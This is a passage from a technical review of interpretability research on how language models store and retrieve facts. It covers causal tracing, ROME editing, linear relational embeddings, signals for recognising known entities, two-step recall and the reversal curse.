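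For the last step, they translated the output of each attention block at the final token into vocabulary scores. In 68% of prompts, at least one block's top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. In the subject's vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. The attention heads must therefore do more than pass on the most prominent information in that vector.

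Some attention heads also seem to store facts themselves. Among the cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head mapped one of the subject's tokens to that answer 30% of the time in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. So even in these older models, MLP layers do not hold all the stored knowledge.

### Evidence from newer models

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg examined enrichment more closely in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), using 2,000 facts for each of two newer models. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they froze the vectors at her name from a given layer upwards and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the answer "German".

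They then searched for the layers up to that point that the model did not need. To skip a layer, they gave it vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates and passed Merkel's vectors directly to a later layer. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layer. They call the remaining layers a path. They repeated the search without the early cut-off to see whether deeper layers could also recall the fact.

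| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of layers on the path, counting the input | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different backup path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the backup path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The results confirm that enrichment for a given fact finishes early. But most facts needed several layers, which is evidence against the idea that one layer stores each fact. The term "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers.

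The backup paths show that deeper layers can retrieve the same fact when an experimenter forces the model to use them. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not normally use these layers for enrichment.

The final vector on a path was often not enough to produce the right answer. Inserting it into all later layers, while the earlier layers held vectors about someone like Gates, gave the right answer for only about 56% of facts in Llama and 44% in Qwen. For the rest, the answer seems to also depend on information that later tokens get from earlier versions of the name's vector.

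Another test by Hochman and colleagues bears on whether the model identifies the entity before looking up its attributes. They inserted vectors from each path into a prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's name. Vectors from at least one point along the main path produced the name for 13% of entities in Llama and 9% in Qwen. A model may thus retrieve a fact from a vector that doesn't readily yield the name. The low figures may also be due to the prompt, since Morand and colleagues recovered far more names from other models with a trained instruction vector.

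The roles of MLP layers and attention in recalling facts seem to vary across models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. GPT and Llama models mostly relied on early MLP layers, as expected. In most Qwen models, and in some DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at the subject's last token also had a large effect.

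Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in their attention layers, but their evidence is mixed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the most influential MLP layers in their noisy state removed 84% of the restoration effect, compared with 8% for attention. They saw a large drop in related tokens only when they set attention outputs to zero over five consecutive layers. Early attention also merges the tokens of a name, so blocking it may stop the model from identifying the subject without removing any stored fact. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception within its family, since it also depended on early attention in the same test.

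The components involved also change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B with the final model. After about 100 billion tokens, the model could answer 80% of questions about locations, such as capitals and headquarters. It needed nearly 300 billion tokens to do as well on questions whose answer was a person's name.

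The number of attention heads that contributed to these facts grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads that served only particular answers changed most. Only about 20% of the heads that had this role at either 838 billion tokens or in the final model, which had trained on 2.7 trillion, had it at both points. MLP layers were more stable. A model can evidently keep the same answer while changing which heads help produce it.

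### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

If causal tracing finds the weights that hold a fact, it ought to show which weights to change. Meng and colleagues tested this by treating an MLP layer as a key-value memory. The key k is the pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and a weight matrix W turns it into the value the layer writes:

v = Wk

At "Space Needle", k identifies the landmark, and v holds what the layer recalls about it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple case in which one large weight links a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge to an output meaning "in San Francisco". In practice, a fact may depend on many weights.

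Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces one value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first average the key over varied texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how the keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves Wk\* + v\* − Wk\* = v\*, so the layer outputs the new value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The factor C⁻¹ keeps this change small for common keys, which protects other facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a set of 10,000 statements.

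Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits work just as well outside the layers that tracing identifies, so a successful edit is not strong support for the tracing results. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers.

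Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and that adding the causal tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The editing method ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, they report the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success.

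This is probably because an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that hold it. If some layer writes "Paris" strongly enough at "Space Needle" before the attention heads read from that position, the original "Seattle" no longer matters. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit can work at any stage of processing that the fact has to pass through.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the first sign of South Africa after "Elon Musk was born in" appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The model evidently processed the new fact differently from the old one.

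The trace can also depend on wording. Benz and colleagues asked for the Eiffel Tower's city in three ways, and the traces pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. They chose these cases to demonstrate a software tool, so the examples don't show how common such shifts are.

Tracing may still help find a part of a network that is generally suitable for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing results with editing success in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the two correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers with stronger average tracing effects also gave better edits. These results need not conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact.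 Some new editing methods, such as *Moir* (2026), still use tracing averages to choose which block of layers to edit in each model.

The answer also depends on how researchers locate the fact and what they expect the edit to do. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used probes to find the layers where information about the sport first builds up at the athlete's name, then retrained only the MLP weights in those layers.

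These edits were more robust than edits to components selected by causal tracing. The model was less likely to reveal the old answer in a multiple-choice question, or to recover it after retraining on other edited facts. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to select components that extract the answer, so editing them can leave the original fact in the subject's vector. Finding the enrichment step therefore seems to help in changing the stored fact, and not just the model's completion of one prompt.

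### Recognising a known entity

Enrichment can only supply facts that the model has learned. If asked about an invented basketball player, the model should ideally decline to answer, which requires some signal that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such signals in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024).

They searched for them with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction, called a latent, often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

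Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then measured how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown entities' names, and used the difference as its score. A latent that was active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

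The researchers ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the top ones, so a latent that worked only for films would not qualify. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the "unknown" latent responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". It also responded to "Michael Joordan", so a misspelling can activate it even when the person is famous.

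To test whether these signals affect behaviour, they asked the chat-trained version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. It refused to answer some of them. When they steered with the "unknown" latent, it refused nearly all. Steering with the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

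The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so adding them could push the model well outside its normal range. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This direction therefore seems to help determine whether the model answers.

The same directions affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, heads that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a known name than of an unknown one. Adding the "unknown" direction at a famous name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The directions probably change the key vector at the name, so that queries from the end of the prompt match it less or more. If the heads no longer attend to the name, they can't extract its attributes, even if enrichment has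 already put them there.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar entities suppress them. This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write.

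Recognising an entity is thus different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of whether the model knows the fact, just before the chat model begins its answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best latent separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This signal is much too weak to prevent most invented answers.

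### Recall in two steps

Some questions require a model to recall one fact in order to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model can first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model has to represent Texas even though the prompt never mentions it.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the MLP layers with sparse features, similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote the name of a capital to raise the logit for "Austin".

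Researchers tested whether the model used the state as an intermediate step by replacing its Texas features with California features from another prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. This is good evidence that the model represented the state and used it to find the capital.

The same analysis found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to "Austin". The two cities often appear together in text, so a model could learn to associate them without using Texas as an intermediate step. Both routes were active at once, so a correct answer alone does not show which one the model relied on. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so it does not explain how the attention heads select what to copy.

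The layer at which a model identifies the intermediate entity also matters. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in open-weight models. The models typically identified the performer, John Lennon, in early layers and found his spouse in later ones. If a model identifies Lennon too late, it may already have passed the layers that could supply facts about him.

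To test this, researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones so the model could process them again. In the most successful case, at least one such copy produced the right answer for 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. This measure is lenient because it counts a success at any of the many positions they tried, but the result suggests that a model can have both facts and still fail to combine them in time.

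In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) measured two-step recall. To avoid shortcuts, they removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

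## Relations as linear maps between representations

In the usual account of recall, attention heads at the end of a prompt copy the requested attribute out of the subject's vector. That leaves open what calculation turns the vector for France into a prediction of "Paris". Transformer layers are highly non-linear, so the calculation could in principle differ for every country. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a single affine map comes close to reproducing it. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix W and then adds a constant vector b:

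object ≈ W · subject + b

The subject representation is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, usually in a middle layer. The object representation is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix W and bias b depend on the relation but not on the subject, so one map for "capital of" should take France to "Paris" and Japan to "Tokyo". Hernandez and colleagues call such a map a linear relational embedding, and later papers also call it a relation operator.

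### Deriving the map from the model

Instead of training a probe, Hernandez and colleagues took W and b from the model's own derivatives. Let F(s) be the last-layer vector that the model computes when the subject's vector is s and the prompt asks for a capital. The Jacobian J of F is a matrix of slopes, in which each entry gives the rate at which one number in the output changes with one number in s. Close to an example subject sᵢ, calculus gives

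F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) = Jᵢs + (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

This holds for any smooth function if s is near enough to sᵢ. The hypothesis is that it also holds for other subjects of the relation, which may be far away. Hernandez and colleagues therefore calculated both parts for eight example subjects and averaged them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The averaged slopes were too shallow, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model. They suggest that the slopes were too shallow because of layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network.

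They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token. This measures agreement with the model, although they tested only facts that the model got right. Causality is the success rate of edits that use the map in reverse. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they took the last-layer vector o′ that the model computes for the guitarist Cat Stevens and solved for the change in Davis's vector that should produce it:

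Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The edit succeeds if the model outputs "guitar" when s + Δs replaces s. An exact inverse of W would magnify the directions in which W has almost no effect, so the method inverts W only along its strongest directions.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that vectors have two numbers and that the model's calculation for "capital of" is F(x, y) = (2y, x²). The logit for "Paris" is the first number of the output, the logit for "Rome" is minus the first number, and the logit for "Tokyo" is the second number. Two example countries give W and b:

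| | France | Japan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vector s | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| Output F(s) | (2, 1), so "Paris" | (2, 9), so "Tokyo" | |
| Jacobian J, row by row | [0, 2], [2, 0] | [0, 2], [6, 0] | W = [0, 2], [4, 0] |
| F(s) − Js | (0, −1) | (0, −9) | b = (0, −5) |

The map is therefore (2y, 4x − 5). Italy, at (2, −3), was not used in the calculation. For Italy, the model outputs (−6, 4) and the map gives (−6, 3). The second numbers differ, but "Rome" has the highest logit in both cases, so the map counts as faithful for Italy. Without b, the map would give (−6, 8) and the top token would be "Tokyo".

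To edit Italy's capital to "Paris", we take France's output as the target. Italy's output has to change by (2, 1) − (−6, 4) = (8, −3), and inverting W gives the required change in the subject vector, (−0.75, 4). This moves Italy's vector to (1.25, 1), close to France's. The model's output there is (2, 1.56), so its answer is "Paris".

The map gives the wrong answer for a country at (−3, 1). The model's output is (2, 9), which favours "Tokyo", but the map gives (2, −17), which favours "Paris". The slope of x² changes sign at zero, so slopes measured on one side of zero have the wrong sign for the other. If a relation's subjects lie on both sides of such a turning point, no single W fits them all.

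### Which relations fit

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations were factual, such as the sport an athlete plays, and the rest concerned common sense, word forms and stereotypes. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as GPT-J for more than half of the subjects. Average faithfulness across all 47 was 0.59, compared with 0.43 without the β correction. Relations that scored well in GPT-J also tended to score well in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

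Simpler maps did worse, including one that added a constant without multiplying by W and a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. Applying the method to the name's input vector, before any layer had enriched it, also gave low scores. Wording made little difference for the relations they checked. Four phrasings of the question about capitals gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested linearity in two models with a different kind of probe and also found that paraphrasing had only a slight effect.

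Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and relations with more faithful maps were also easier to edit (correlation of 0.84 across relations). This is evidence that the model uses the directions in the map. But causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, so an edit can succeed without an accurate map if it pushes the subject's vector far enough towards another answer. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of inverted directions separately for each relation to make the edits work as well as possible.

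Linear maps approximated some relations very poorly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated process over several layers.

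How well the map fits also depends on the layer. For athletes and their sports, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, then failed abruptly. When the prompt contained only names followed directly by sports, the map kept working in later layers. The model also uses the vector at an athlete's name to predict the next word. If that word is "plays", the late layers may discard information about the sport to make room for the prediction.

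A relation's linear map can recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues had GPT-J complete a sentence after a prompt that repeated a false version of it, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The false text had evidently changed the output without removing the fact from the subject's vector.

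### What W and b contribute

The toy example needed both the matrix and the constant, but real relations differ in how much they depend on each. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compared the full map with W alone on word pairs from a standard analogy test. For 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, W alone matched GPT-J's answers 90% of the time and the full map 95%. For the other relations, which concerned meanings and facts, W alone matched 40% of the time and the full map 61%.

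Xia and Kalita also tested several languages in Llama-7b. In German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W alone scored 56% on plurals and the full map scored 68%. For the colours of things, the scores were 19% and 70%, and adding a constant to the subject's vector without using W scored 45%. A constant can do well on colours because it can raise the logits of all colour words, leaving only a few candidates, but it cannot do much for plurals because nearly every noun has a different answer. They did not try any edits, so their results concern only faithfulness.

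### Operators that work for several relations

If each operator encoded only one relation, it should fail on the subjects of other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They trained operators to produce the correct answers, then applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. They worked mainly in GPT-J, using the original 47 relations and an extended set of 79.

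Many operators were interchangeable. The dataset has three relations about gender stereotypes, whose subjects are occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. Each of their operators scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation operator did better on personal characteristics than the operator trained for them. The operators for the inside and outside colours of fruit also performed about equally well on either task, but scored only around 0.3. Operators for relations with nothing in common scored close to zero on each other's subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed the same pattern.

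Christ and colleagues conclude that the operators are mostly "property extractors". On this reading, the operator for "city in country" extracts any country information in the subject's vector, and much the same operator can extract the likely birthplace of someone with a given name. Some overlaps have even less to do with meaning, such as the operator for a word's first letter also working on superlatives, probably because "tall" and "tallest" start with the same token.

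The overlap makes the operators highly redundant. Stored separately, 47 matrices for GPT-J take 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network, a shared structure that generates each matrix from a vector for the relation's name. It used fewer than a million numbers and was more accurate than much larger sets of separately trained matrices. But its accuracy on new facts was modest, reaching 0.42 on the extended set, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

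Outside arithmetic, the network produced a successful operator for a relation it had not seen in training only when the training set contained a very similar relation. After training on arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number times 9", it produced operators for unseen arithmetic relations with an average accuracy of 0.96. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, whereas there is no obvious midpoint between "capital of" and "mother of".

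### Why some relations are more linear

How linear a relation is depends partly on the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a relation's linearity is highly correlated with how often its subjects and objects occur together in that text. The correlation held at every stage of training, so it does not simply reflect how capable the model has become. If "France" and "Paris" appear together far more often than a typical company and its chief executive, that would help explain why an affine map fits capitals but not chief executives.

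Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, checked this in OLMo-3-7B, whose training data are public. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone, and only 0.14 with the frequency of the subject.

They found a better predictor of a map's faithfulness in the subject's vector. For France, for example, they used the prompt "[country] is known for" and calculated the model's Jacobian at several other countries. They subtracted each of those countries' vectors from France's, multiplied each difference by the other country's Jacobian, and averaged the results. Ranking every token in the vocabulary by this average gives an "entity lens", which shows what the model associates with France more than with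 the other countries. They then looked up the rank of the model's answer to a specific question, such as "Paris" for the capital. Although the prompt doesn't mention capitals, the median rank of a relation's answers had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of that relation's map.

| Relation | Subjects per possible answer | Median rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
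| Athlete's sport | 64 | 17 | 0.95 |
| Landmark's continent | 189 | 270 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 1 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Person's occupation | 27 | 550 | 0.71 |
| Company's headquarters | 4 | 17,000 | 0.54 |
| Country's currency | 1.3 | 31,000 | 0.40 |
| Person's father | 1 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 1 | 32,000 | 0.05 |

The capital and father relations both have a different answer for almost every subject, but a linear map fits only the capital relation. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning how prominent the answer is in the subject's vector. A linear map also works well for the continents of landmarks, but for a different reason. There are so few continents that the map can be right even if the continent is not prominent in the landmark's vector.

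Some high scores are also easier to reach than they seem, because scoring counts only the first token of an answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", which is little evidence of whether the model can name the right university.

The lens predicted faithfulness less well in the six other models, with correlations from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, simply decoding the subject's vector into tokens predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 against 0.66), and the lens's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. The idea that linearity depends on the subject's vector has more support than the lens as a way of measuring that dependence.

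The lens also showed that the model had confused some entities with others. For the actor Barry Sobel, its top tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If the model has linked a name to the wrong entity, a relation operator can work correctly and still return a fact about someone else.

### Storing facts in the geometry of vectors

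*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) gives a theory of why a subject's vector might contain many answers at once. Earlier theories treat a network's weights as a memory that links unrelated vectors, so the number of attention and MLP weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. The paper shows that a transformer can instead store the facts in the subjects' vectors and use a small MLP to select the relevant fact.

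Suppose there are N subjects, R relations and N possible answers. Each answer gets a code of 6 log₂ N numbers, each 1 or −1. A subject's vector is a stack of R codes, one for each relation. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a code has 72 numbers and the vector needs 16 × 72 + 1 = 1,153 numbers.

When the prompt asks for relation j, the MLP applies this formula to each number v in block ℓ of the stack:

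ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f), where f = 2|ℓ − j|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the requested block f is 0, and the formula returns v unchanged. In every other block f is at least 2, so both terms are zero, and only the code for the requested answer remains. The MLP contains no facts, and its width grows with R log N instead of with the number of facts. The subjects' vectors now hold the facts, so the total number of parameters is similar.

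Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to see whether they would learn such a solution. With 16 relations, the models learned all the facts once their vectors had 128 dimensions, far fewer than the proof requires. When the subjects' vectors were kept at their random starting values, the models needed 512. To test the mechanism, the researchers froze a trained MLP, invented new facts and wrote them directly into the subjects' vectors. Without retraining, the model answered many of the questions about these new facts, which an MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done.

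The errors also fitted the theory when the vectors had too few dimensions. With 48 dimensions, 84% of wrong answers matched the right subject but the wrong relation, which is like giving someone's employer when asked for their birthplace. If the errors were random, 0.4% would be of this kind.

This causal evidence is limited to small models and artificial facts. For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues used probes. They trained a linear map for each relation to go from the subject's vector to the output vector of the correct answer's first token, and tested it on subjects left out of training. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. This table averages five models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters:

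| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank, input vectors | Mean reciprocal rank, best layer | Correct answer ranked first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

The scores on input vectors are already substantial, perhaps because a person's name often indicates their gender or language. The rise from these scores to the best layer's is better evidence of enrichment. The language model Claude compiled the facts for these tests, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment in three of the models on a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. At the best layer, the correct answer ranked first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

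Ravfogel and colleagues contrast this with the 2023 study, which they say reported a lack of linear encoding. They attribute the difference to their larger training sets and to their scoring method, which scores a map on the direction of its output vector, not its length. The two studies also tested for different things. Hernandez and colleagues derived each map from the model's slopes at eight subjects, so a map could succeed only if the model's own calculation was nearly linear. A trained probe can find an answer that is encoded linearly even if the model retrieves it non-linearly.

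The 2023 and 2026 results conflict less than they appear to. The 2023 failures concern particular relations, and the clearest of them, between companies and their chief executives, was not in the 2026 tests. Averages over a whole category can also hide relations that fit badly. In the Wikipedia data, the probes ranked the correct language first about 85% of the time, but the correct birthplace only 30 to 40% of the time. Both studies are consistent with a model that stores many attributes linearly but uses a linear readout for only some of them.

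### Category relations

The relation in "a robin is a bird" is hierarchical, unlike the one in "the capital of France is Paris". A robin is also an animal, so the relation has more than one correct answer for "robin". Much of the research on such relations therefore looks at how the vectors for categories are arranged, instead of fitting a map from one vector to another.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises an influential proposal by Park and colleagues, in which concepts are directions and a hierarchy appears as right angles between them. If one direction separates animals from other things, the step from "animal" to "bird" should be at a right angle to it, so that exchanging "bird" for "fish" changes the kind of animal without making it any less of an animal. The paper also notes evidence that some concepts need more than one dimension.

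*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for this pattern. The study took its categories from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general and more specific ones. The researchers first examined word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The directions in which these vectors vary most separated broad categories, and directions with less variation separated finer categories within them. Language models showed the same arrangement.

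Word statistics can produce this structure without any explicit rule about categories. "Robin" and "sparrow" both occur near words like "nest" and "wings". "Robin" and "salmon" share fewer neighbours, and "robin" and "hammer" share fewer still. The broadest divisions account for the largest differences, so they dominate the first directions. If so, the right angles are an approximate by-product of the statistics, and the hierarchy can be real and robust even if the angles aren't exact.

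This work is about general nouns. It shows that a model's vectors reflect that robins are birds, but an entity in the strict sense is an individual, such as one particular robin. A model might represent a named bird in a story as a robin and still fail to distinguish it from another robin in the same story.

### Whether the relation itself has a representation

All of this could be true of a model that represents only properties of entities. France's vector would contain "Paris" the way it contains "French", and "capital of" would only be a name people give to one way of reading the vector. The interchangeable operators of Christ and colleagues fit this view, and so does the success of a lens that uses no information about the relation.

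The model must also represent which property the prompt asks for, since the same vector for Australia has to lead to "Canberra" or "Sydney" depending on the question. Rohweder and colleagues looked for this information by splitting operators into two parts. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built one operator for capitals and another for largest cities. Each operator adds a constant to a part that depends on the country. The researchers combined the constant from the capital operator with the country-dependent part of the largest-city operator.

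The hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, as many as the intact capital operator did. The constant alone gave no correct capitals. The opposite hybrid gave the correct largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the intact operator. A similar exchange between the operators for an athlete's sport and playing position also left most answers unchanged. In these cases, the constant seems to determine the relation, while the other part supplies information about the subject. The constant is computed from runs on prompts that ask about the same relation, so it captures what those runs have in common at the end of the prompt.

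The test covers only two pairs of relations, and even the intact operators failed for 10 of the 22 countries. A person's mother and father would make a harder test because both answers are people, but the operators for those relations almost never work. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the strength of the country part after looking at some of the subjects used in the test.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model represents the requested relation while it answers a question. The evidence is weaker that the model represents a relation as a lasting link between two entities. A relation operator maps a representation of France to a prediction of the token "Paris", and none of these experiments tests whether that prediction shares anything with the vector the model builds when Paris is the subject. Inverting W also doesn't show that a model can get from Paris back to France,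 because the experimenter does the inverting.

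## Why a fact learned in one direction may fail in the other

A model trained on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can usually name Tom Smith's wife. If no training text gives the fact the other way round, the model usually cannot name Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model with this problem fails the test that it should be able to identify an entity from any fact about it.

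The model has learned a triple (A, R, B) and has to find A from B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. If R is "wife", for example, R⁻¹ is "husband". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual shorthand, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", can mislead because exchanging A and B does not always give a valid inverse. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. Calling a mental illness the same as a physical illness, for example, means something very different from the reverse. A model that reversed every sentence would make many mistakes, so fair tests use relations with a clear inverse, such as marriage.

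### The original experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this failure by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on new text. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts could not be in any model's earlier training data. The new training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A further set of facts appeared in both orders, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible.

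After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When it had to give the description for a name, it scored 0.1%. For facts it learned with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In 12 training runs across four model sizes, the correct name was no more probable in the reverse test than a random name from the training set. A larger dataset did not help the smallest model, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

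Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. When given the celebrity's name, it named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know which orders GPT-4 had seen in training. Parents of celebrities are also usually more obscure than their children, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

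### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The reversal curse concerns stored knowledge. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost perfectly. With both names in the prompt, an attention head at the last token can find "Mary Stone" and copy her husband's name, "Tom Smith". When the prompt doesn't state the fact, the model has to get "Tom Smith" from the vector it builds at "Mary Stone".

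Berglund and colleagues suggest why a model's representation of Mary Stone may lack information about Tom Smith. Learning to predict her name from his can add information about her to his representation. Adding information about him to hers would also make sense, but the training update depends only on the current prediction, which does not require it.

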